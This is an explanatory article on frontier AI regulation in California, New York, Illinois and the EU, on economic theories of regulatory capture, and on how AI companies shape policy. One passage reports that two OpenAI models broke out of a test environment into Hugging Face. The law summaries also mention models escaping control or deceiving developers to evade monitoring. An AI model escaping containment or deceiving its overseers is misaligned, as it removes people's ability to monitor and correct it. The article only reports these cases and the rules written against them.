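# Challenges to AI governance: regulatory capture, the cost of safety rules to innovation, and AI companies' resistance to outside oversight

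## Who regulates advanced AI, and what can go wrong

AI governance is the laws, public institutions and voluntary practices that societies use to try to steer how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate concerns general-purpose models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program and analyse across many fields. A few companies train the most capable of these models. Binding rules for the models are recent. The European Union's began to apply in August 2025, and California's, the first in the United States, in January 2026. People disagree about whether such rules are too weak, too costly or unworkable, and the companies are heavily involved in that debate.

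### Companies, public bodies and evaluators

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Each law defines which models it covers, usually with a compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation above which the law applies. California, New York and Illinois all set theirs at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Only a handful of models had passed that threshold by July 2026, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

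The main document in this field is the safety framework, in which a developer publicly states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of danger. Large developers were writing these frameworks before any state required them. State law now requires these developers to publish and follow a framework, but they still choose the danger levels and the responses.

The public bodies differ a good deal in strength. California's Office of Emergency Services collects reports from developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. New York is placing a new office inside its Department of Financial Services and will charge large developers for its running costs. Illinois gives the work to its emergency management agency and attorney general. These offices receive documents and review incident reports, but none of them approves a model before its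 release. The attorney general can sue if a large developer breaks the law or departs from its own framework.

The EU's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has more direct powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also require a company to take a model off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao (高), 2026), a Chinese business news report on the new phase of enforcement. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety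 incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's models or checks its safety practices. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use such evaluators and how much the evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but neither state requires developers to hire one. Illinois will require large developers to hire one starting in 2028. The developer will still choose and pay the evaluator, which can inspect and report but cannot halt a release.

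AI developers know far more about their models and the risks than regulators do, an advantage known as information asymmetry. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breakout from a company blog post. The AI Office's model-evaluation unit had 36 staff that month, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Most of the duties below are meant to give the state some of the developers' knowledge.

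### The rules as of December 2026

California's law and the EU's are already in operation. New York and Illinois have enacted theirs, but both start on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Incident reports | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
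| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | As in California, without the whistleblower rules; also file a statement of ownership and contacts | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in California; also file a statement of ownership and contacts, and hire an independent auditor every year | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
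| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers of such models on the EU market; extra duties for the most advanced, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Keep technical documentation and a copyright policy; for the most advanced models, notify the Commission and assess and reduce systemic risks | Serious incidents "without undue delay" | Duties August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law targets a narrow class of disasters. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).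 The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's danger thresholds, its security for unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. Internal use matters because a developer may run a powerful model for months before releasing it. Large developers therefore send the state a summary of any assessment of these internal risks, normally every three months.

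The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

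New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought it close to California's text. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer determines that it has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. This leaves less time for an internal inquiry than California's 15 days. The New York office may also write further reporting rules.

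Illinois went furthest with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In the version the state senate passed, neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer may insist that the review take place on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report and sends the same version to the state, so the auditor sees more than the government does. The audit checks only whether the developer complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties, so a developer with a lax framework could follow it faithfully and pass.

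These laws apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, so their reach extends well beyond those states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. Connecticut has adopted the same two thresholds for a whistleblower law, according to Wilson Sonsini's summary of the Illinois act.

In Europe, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must provide documentation. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission when they know they are building one, and assess and mitigate its systemic risks. The Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. In the year before August 2026, its AI Office held technical talks with them but had no enforcement powers.

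The United States has no general federal law on frontier models. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across both chambers in September. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, meaning that the national law would cancel or block state laws on the same subject (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also working on a text that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override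 state laws.

Congress has passed none of these. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026), written a month after the November midterm elections, still describes a patchwork and treats a federal standard as something the incoming Democratic majorities might bring. President Trump did tell several departments, in an executive order of June 2, 2026, to take a more active role on AI risks. Wilson Sonsini reads the order as keeping to the administration's preference for voluntary cooperation with companies.

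### What counts as regulatory capture

Critics of almost every one of these measures have used the phrase "regulatory capture", often without saying what they mean. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a policy outcome that both goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers.

Companies can therefore influence a rule without capturing the regulator. They know things that regulators need to know, and Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as both inevitable and desirable. California's legislators wrote in the preamble to SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and then made the practice compulsory. The companies' habits shaped the rule, but to call it capture, a critic would have to show that industry influence left the public worse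 off than it would have been under some other rule the legislature could have passed.

A rule can be bad without being the result of regulatory capture. For example, a small company might train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and so escape the state laws altogether. California's legislators wrote that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. If this gap leads to harm, the cause may be poor foresight, or a deliberate choice to spare small firms that turned out badly. The gap would be a case of capture only if companies pressed for it and got it.

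The definition of regulatory capture covers rules that are too weak as well as rules that are too strict. Most commentators on AI use the term only for the second case, in which established companies welcome heavy regulation because it keeps new rivals out. Yet when Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none.

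The difficult part of the test is defining "the public interest". Across 17 interviews, the experts named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but others named innovation, competitiveness, privacy or legal certainty. The same policy may look like a sound compromise to someone who puts innovation first and like capture to someone who puts safety first. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the list leaves out those companies' own idea of the public interest. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured, but they were interviewed before any of the laws in the table existed.

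### Three problems

Industry can capture the rules meant to govern it, or the rules can simply fail to work. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, argues that capture is more likely when technology moves fast, industry knows much more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. It counts AI among the prime examples. Officials who recognise their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, and much of that expertise is in companies with a stake in the answer. But even a regulator under no industry pressure can have too few staff or a badly drawn threshold. Keeping companies at a distance may help against capture but make regulators' ignorance worse.

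Safety rules can also delay or block uses of AI that would benefit the public. A compliance cost is the money and time a company spends to meet a rule, and some of it falls on other people. If a review holds back a model that would have sped up medical research, patients wait longer for the results, probably without ever knowing it. The preamble to SB 53 lists medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science among the possible benefits. The act's revenue threshold is meant to limit the burden. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must publish a basic report with each model and report critical incidents, but it does not need a safety framework and is exempt from the act's civil penalties. It is hard to measure whether this balance is right, because nobody can observe which products or disasters a rule prevented.

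AI companies can also resist outside control by opposing bills, giving evaluators little access or redacting important passages from documents. They have good reasons for some of this. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model, and publishing a detailed account of how a model might help build a weapon is dangerous. Legislators accepted these concerns when they allowed redactions. But outsiders often cannot tell whether a company redacted a passage to protect a secret or to hide an embarrassing test result.

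The three problems are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer campaigns against a bill that would require yearly outside audits, as Illinois now does, and legislators drop the audits before passing the rest. A critic of industry power may call this capture because the company used its influence to remove a public safeguard. An economist may accept the company's argument that the audits would have delayed useful products and caught little, and conclude that legislators were right to drop them. Someone who has tried to test the company's models may see another refusal to let outsiders in. The campaign is consistent with all three accounts. Choosing between them requires knowing what the audits would have found and cost, and whether the company opens its models to independent evaluators when no law compels it.

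## How an industry comes to control its regulator

Since the 1970s, economists have tried to explain how legislators in a democracy can drop a safeguard that was worth more to the public than it cost, even though the people who lose by the decision far outnumber those who gain. The usual starting point is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but most later work on capture builds on it or disputes it.

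### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

Stigler treated regulation as something an industry acquires. Governments can tax, forbid and compel, which no company can lawfully do. An industry might use that power to get a cash subsidy, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices. Stigler expected a politically strong industry to prefer barriers to entry over cash, because newcomers would soon share the cash. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had let in no new major carriers since its creation in 1938. By Stigler's figures, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion or more a year, although the oil industry would have been equally satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash.

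Voters let this happen because elections are infrequent and cover many issues at once. Nobody can vote on oil quotas alone, and few people have reason to study them. But a legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries gives each of them a reason to back an opponent, and they have the money to do it. Political parties need votes and resources, and Stigler described industries supplying both, through campaign contributions, fund-raising work and jobs for party workers.

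*The Logic of Collective Action* (Mancur Olson, 1965) explains why some groups organise and others don't. If a campaign wins something for a whole group, the members who did nothing benefit too, so each member is tempted to leave the work to the others. This free-rider problem is worst in large groups, where each person's share of the gain is small.

Suppose a safety rule costs five companies $200 million each a year and is worth $10 a year to each of 330 million people. The companies lose $1 billion and the public gains $3.3 billion. If a $50 million campaign would defeat the rule, any one of the companies could fund it alone and still come out $150 million ahead in the first year. To raise the same sum in the rule's defence, five million people would each have to give up their entire $10, knowing that the rule, if it survived, would protect them whether they gave or not. For most people,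 even reading the bill would take more than $10 worth of time. Each citizen therefore has good reason to do nothing, but if the companies win, society is $2.3 billion a year worse off.

The example leaves out charities, journalists and wealthy donors, who sometimes take up a cause on behalf of people with little at stake. Stigler admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave, and his own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads. Stigler predicted looser limits where many farmers owned trucks, where the roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long, since trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances. The pattern held across 48 states, but the three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and only about a quarter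 for six-wheel trucks. The railroads' influence was especially plain in Texas and Louisiana, which limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but to 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

A second test, on occupational licensing, gave the theory weaker support. Stigler expected states to license an occupation earlier if it had many members there and if those members were concentrated in cities, where they could organise more easily. More than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant, and Stigler called the results "not robust".

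Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, gave ordinary voters a larger part in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In Peltzman's model a politician sets the price that an industry may charge, and chooses it to win as much political support as possible. Call that support M(p, π). It falls as the price p rises, because customers are voters, and it rises with the industry's profit π, because the industry rewards its friends. The politician raises the price until the next increase would lose as much support from customers as it gained from the industry:

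−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp)

A small cut from the price a monopolist would choose hardly affects profit, but customers still notice it. The politician therefore doesn't let the industry charge the full monopoly price. Customers normally don't get the competitive price either, because a little extra profit wins the politician some support from the industry.

When the public starts to care about a regulated price, each extra dollar on it loses more votes, so in the model the price falls even if the industry lobbies as hard as before. By the same reasoning, legislators would tighten a safety rule after a widely publicised disaster, though probably not as far as a fully informed public would like, and the industry would regain ground as attention faded. Peltzman also expected regulators to lean towards producers in a slump and towards customers in a boom.

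Some rules help both the public and large companies. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, relays two of Peltzman's later examples. American law requires drug makers to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which established companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their compliance costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. The fact that a rule favors large companies is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that they designed it or that the public would be better off without it.

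### How a regulator can gain by keeping quiet

In Stigler's account, politicians more or less know what they are selling. But a legislature often depends on an agency to find out what a company is doing, and the agency may have its own reasons to hide what it finds. Laffont and Tirole modeled this problem with a company, an agency and a legislature in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a 1988 working paper that became a journal article in 1991.

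The company produces a good that the legislature pays for. Each unit costs β − e to make, where β depends on the company's technology and e is the effort its managers put into cutting costs. The technology is either good (low β) or bad (high β). The company knows which, but the legislature sees only the final cost. A company with good technology can therefore pretend to have bad technology, let its managers put in less effort, and collect a payment meant for a company whose technology really is bad. To stop it pretending, the legislature has to leave it some extra profit. Economists call this profit an information rent, because the company earns it only by knowing something that the legislature doesn't.

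The agency investigates and, with some probability, finds proof of which technology the company has. Otherwise it finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it finds and tell the legislature it found nothing. If the proof shows that the company has good technology, revealing it eliminates the company's extra profit, so the company will pay the agency to hide it.

Let R be the profit that the company keeps if the proof stays hidden, and S the reward that the agency gives up by not reporting it. Favours are an inefficient way to pay people, so the company must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency a benefit worth one dollar. Hiding the proof pays both of them when

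R > (1 + λ) × S

If secrecy is worth $90 million to the company, and the company must spend $3 to give agency officials $1 of benefit, a deal is possible whenever the agency's reward for reporting is below $30 million. If officials get nothing extra for reporting an awkward finding, any gain from secrecy makes a deal possible.

Companies can offer regulators benefits other than bribes. Laffont and Tirole mention the hope of a later job with the company (the revolving door), personal friendships, the company not criticising the agency in public, and help through elected officials who have influence over the agency. Stricter ethics laws raise λ by making such favours costlier to deliver. The legislature can also raise S by rewarding agencies for what they find.

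The legislature's other defence is to reduce R. In the model, it does this by weakening the company's incentives to cut costs, with a contract closer to one that reimburses whatever the company spends. The company then earns less extra profit from good technology, so it has less reason to hide that technology. The result for the public is higher prices and wasted effort. Under the best available arrangement, the company never bribes the agency, but the need to prevent bribes makes regulation worse. The absence of bribery therefore doesn't show that industry influence is harmless.

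The agency can help an interest group only by withholding evidence from the legislature, so the groups with power over it are those that gain when the legislature is ill-informed. Laffont and Tirole concluded in the 1991 article that an interest group has more power when it wants inefficient regulation. A company and the people living near its factory can therefore end up on the same side. If the factory's output causes pollution, both may gain from hidden evidence, because an ill-informed legislature orders less production. If the legislature is instead buying pollution controls, it buys fewer when it is ill-informed, so the neighbours gain nothing from the agency's silence.

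The model assumes that the legislature serves the public, a simplification Laffont and Tirole acknowledged. It fits best where one body inspects and another decides, as will happen with the outside audits in Illinois.

### Influence without a deal

Regulators can also come to favour an industry without gaining anything from it. James Kwak, a law professor, called this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a study of American bank regulation before the 2008 crash. According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Kwak argued that the financial sector won over federal agencies partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public. Regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, consider higher in status or know socially. A bank examiner who studied with bankers, admires their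 expertise and meets them every week may, without breaking any ethics law, find their arguments persuasive and those of a consumer group naive.

Cultural capture is hard to prove, however. Kwak wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), a blog post about the study, that it was difficult to tell apart from "plain old ideology". An official may favour light regulation because of years spent in the industry's company or because of an economics course. Either way, the official will make the same decisions, and they may be right.

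In a law review article, Reiss (2014) objected that calling close relations between industry and regulators "capture" condemns them from the start and hides their public benefits. Other scholars encourage this contact because regulators need industry's knowledge. But Reiss's objection doesn't resolve Kwak's worry, because the contact that informs officials can also shape what they consider reasonable.

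Companies sometimes have help from people with no commercial interest. The economist Bruce Yandle described such alliances in the essay *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which takes its title from laws in the American South that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, had a financial motive to keep the laws in place because their lawful competitors had to shut for the day. The two groups didn't need to meet or agree on anything. The Baptists' moral argument gave politicians a reason they could state in public for supporting laws that also benefited the bootleggers.

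The alliance between bootleggers and Baptists helps explain how a politician can defend a vote that enriches an industry, which is a difficulty in Stigler's theory. It can also affect the details of a rule, because a commercial ally will tend to push for the version that helps its business, while moral campaigners may be content to win any version. Sunday closing suited the bootleggers because it stopped lawful sales without stopping people from drinking. An effective ban on alcohol would have ruined them. The Baptists could still have been right about drink. Similarly, when an AI company and safety campaigners back the same bill, the company's possible profit is a reason to read the details closely, but it isn't an argument against the bill.

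### What it takes to prove capture

Stigler thought that economists should infer a law's real purpose from its effects, by finding out who gained and concluding that the law was meant for them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that economists who use this method will find capture almost everywhere. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some.

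Carpenter and Moss discuss American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large companies stopped asking for changes once they had met the limits, and presumed that they now valued the expense as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might have lasted because American law is hard to change or because the public liked it. They apply the same scrutiny to a favourite quotation in the field. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission "is, or can be made, of great use to the railroads". Olney was making a prediction, and the letter doesn't show that it came true.

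Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that the industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture should therefore show three things:

- what the public interest required, in terms specific enough for others to prove wrong;
- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- that the industry meant this to happen and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

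In the example of the five companies, the $3.3 billion benefit and $1 billion cost would serve as the account of the public interest. A critic would still have to show that legislators weakened the rule, that the companies tried to make them do so, and that the campaign changed the result. Showing that the companies saved money wouldn't be enough. This test is stricter than Wei and colleagues' definition, which requires industry influence but not intent. Carpenter has also suggested, in ProMarket, measuring the public interest by the laws a legislature has passed. That works for an agency that departs from its instructions, but it is little use when the complaint is that industry shaped the law itself.

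The standard is so demanding that it will miss some real cases, since companies rarely publish their intentions. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may diagnose capture too seldom, but they consider false alarms the more common mistake. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, one of Stigler's examples, is probably the closest to a proven American case, but even there they call proof that the airlines' own actions caused the policy "elusive".

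Capture can be weak or strong. It is weak if industry influence makes a regulation less useful but the public is still better off with it than without it. It is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new law and agency. Suppose the five companies get the safety rule weakened until it yields $1.5 billion in benefits and costs $400 million. The net gain falls from $2.3 billion a year to $1.1 billion, but the capture is weak because repealing the rule would lose that remaining gain. If the companies instead turned the rule into a licence that kept out every competitor, and customers lost more through higher prices than they gained in safety, the capture would be strong. Because the distinction depends only on results, even a regulation written entirely to please an industry is weakly captured if the public still comes out ahead. Moss and Carpenter suspect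 that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

Stigler worried mostly about industries that acquire rules to shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss call the opposite case "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules loosened or left unenforced, against the public interest. They think most complaints about capture in recent decades have been of this kind. Preemption can be one of its tools. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. A critic would still have to meet all three parts of the test to call that capture. But where companies have weakened a useful rule, deregulation would remove what is left of it, and the remedy is a stronger rule or a new regulator.

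### The offshore oil regulator

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Commentators quickly blamed regulatory capture. The Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, also collected the government's revenue from it. Government investigators had already reported that some of the agency's staff took gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with people in the industry. A columnist in *The Wall Street Journal* called the agency a rubber stamp for BP, the company drilling the well.

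Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of public policy, re-examined the charge in *Captured by Disaster* (2014), a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) summarises the main findings. Most of the misconduct described in the worst reports from before the spill took place in the revenue-collection unit, which was separate from the regulatory offices in location and function. The most damaging evidence was therefore about people who didn't regulate drilling. Carrigan added that Congress would probably have noticed if revenue collection had been undermining safety work. This argument is weaker, because Congress had for years focused mainly on revenue and seldom examined the agency's safety work.

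The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017), still counts the industry's dealings with a weak regulator among the causes of the disaster. The agency had allowed BP and dozens of other companies to drill without permits that the law required to protect endangered species. Press reports in May 2010 also described fraternising at one of the agency's offices in Louisiana. Carpenter and Moss cite those reports and find capture plausible but not proven. To meet their standard, someone would have to show that the oil companies did something to bring about a particular lax decision on drilling safety.

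## How AI companies shape what policymakers know

Researchers have collected a lot of evidence about what AI companies do to influence policy, but much less about whether it changes decisions. Most of the evidence concerns how companies influence what officials know.

### What policy experts reported in early 2024

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews about how AI companies influence American policy. They interviewed congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Interviewees were given a list of methods of influence drawn from research on other industries, which they could add to, and named the methods that mattered most in AI.

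| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Put their case to officials at meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or favour researchers whose work reaches officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold some facts and publicise others | 9 |
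| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical skill or fame | 7 |
| Media capture | Pay for content, host events with news outlets, befriend journalists | 7 |

As examples of agenda-setting, interviewees said that companies regularly told officials that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, or presented policy as a choice between safety and innovation. A former congressional staffer said that companies also like to argue about engineering details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows the statistics better and can always produce more of them.

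Companies do far more advocacy than anyone else. Industry hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. It also accounted for 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year.

Most interviewees feared weak rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and two of them were doubtful. An economist said the idea didn't apply to an industry where a single training run costs a billion dollars, since few newcomers could afford to enter anyway. A think-tank executive said developers weren't yet seeking such barriers because they had not made their products profitable. The executive's reason is now weaker. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion.

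The interviews are good evidence of which methods informed people had noticed by early 2024, but not of how well those methods work. A score of 15 means that a method came up in 15 interviews, with a list of methods in front of the interviewee. A method that leaves few traces would score low however effective it was. Wei and colleagues did not choose the interviewees at random, and they warned against concluding that companies had already captured American AI policy.

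### What journalists reported from 2023 to 2025

A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), used news coverage instead of interviews. The researchers drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture from research and press reports. They then looked for these patterns in 100 articles published around the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and found 249 instances.

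The largest group was "narrative capture", in which companies or their allies portray regulation as unnecessary, excessive or obsolete. The leading narratives were that "regulation stifles innovation" and that rules are "red tape". Another large group, "elusion of law", covered breaches and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

The 249 instances include only behaviour that was reported. Journalists write more about lobbying when a summit or a vote is near, and they seldom write about a private phone call over the wording of a clause. Some of the instances also fall outside the definition of capture that Wei and colleagues use. Breaking copyright law, for example, may do harm, but it does not in itself influence a policymaker.

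The count also can't show whether anyone was persuaded. Birhane and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, at first called for "simplification" of EU rules and by October 2025 was openly advocating deregulation. Companies had been asking for lighter rules throughout, but she may have listened to them, to member governments or to economists, and the argument that regulation stifles innovation may be partly right. In the University of Edinburgh's press release about the research, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a member of the team accepts that the findings can't establish a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

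In both studies, framing the debate ranks at or near the top among methods of capture. This agreement has some value as evidence because one group of researchers asked insiders and the other read newspapers, but both groups started with a list of known methods and looked for matches.

### Withheld facts and ready-made drafts

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published less about the model than it had about earlier ones, although developers still normally disclosed certain data at the time. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, a researcher at a European think tank, cited this as an example of information management. Other interviewees pointed to secrecy about the contents of training data and to companies' claims not to know about working conditions at their data suppliers. In Laffont and Tirole's model, an agency discovers the truth and hides it from the legislature, but an AI developer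 can often prevent the agency from discovering it.

Companies also choose which facts to publicise. A think-tank leader described them sharing selected examples of responsible use, partly to suggest that the government had less need to step in. Even if all the examples are true, an official who sees only these will underestimate the problems, and can't correct for the missing cases without another source.

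AI companies can give policymakers early versions of rules as well as information. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework, and several companies agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. This is consistent with California's later SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

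By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was circulating a draft of an entire federal bill, which someone leaked to the press. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it had shared a draft with a small number of congressional offices because policymakers wanted to see what its published proposals would look like as legislation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mainly about AI and its risks, quotes and rejects this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He objects both to the bill's terms and to Anthropic offering them as a "template or anchor" from which Congress would start.

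The worry about anchoring is reasonable. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the stage before a formal proposal may be the most important, because it determines what the draft law looks like. But Cimino's account is also plausible. Congressional offices are short of people who can write a technical bill, and a company that has spent months promoting an idea can expect those offices to ask it for the text. If Congress passes a law, comparing it with the draft will make it easier to judge how much the draft mattered.

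### When the experts work for the companies

Officials who distrust a company's account need other experts to consult, but executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside specialists as "old" and out of date, according to an expert at a technical research organisation. The executives instead promote "the builders", who supposedly don't fear AI because they understand how it works. Not all builders share this view. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns and later joined a protest outside the company's headquarters.

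Some of the expertise inside government also depends on industry money. Wei and colleagues cite a 2023 *Politico* report that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were funding key congressional staff in the AI debate. A former staffer told the researchers that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to choose "the most extreme" forms of regulation. This may be because the specialists had absorbed the industry's outlook, or because they had spotted provisions that would not have worked.

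The revolving door between government and industry raises a similar problem. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official with a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. O later co-founded the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from the act's requirements. Another interviewee recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, had left for a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI.

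By hiring a former official, each company gained someone who knows how decisions get made and whose calls former colleagues will return, though neither case shows that the hire changed a law. The interviewees disagreed about how much this mattered in early 2024, and two thought it was not yet a major issue. Several expected it to grow once rules existed, because the people who wrote the rules would be valuable to the companies that had to follow them. An executive at an advocacy group compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible experts either worked in the industry or hoped to.

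A ban on such moves could weaken oversight, because someone who has never worked at a frontier developer may not know which internal records to ask for or when an answer is evasive. Wei and colleagues therefore say that limits on moving between government and industry must be balanced against the government's need for skilled people.

### University research and technical standards

Many of the academics officials might turn to for independent advice also have ties to the companies. Companies fund laboratories, endow professorships and pay for academics' time away from teaching. Research on large models also takes more computing power than universities have, so academics often need a company's help. A think-tank leader told Wei and colleagues that this dependence favours research useful to whoever owns the computers.

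A company can affect policy without changing anyone's mind, by finding scholars who already agree with it and giving them more time, money and prominence. They may be sincere and their published work may be sound, but officials will hear one side of a scholarly dispute more often than the other.

In an interview, an AI ethics researcher recalled talking at FAccT, an academic conference, with a small group of people who were highly critical of corporate influence. The researcher asked how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and a large percentage had. This is one person's memory of one conversation, but it suggests that even the industry's critics have ties to it, and that those ties had not stopped them from criticizing it.

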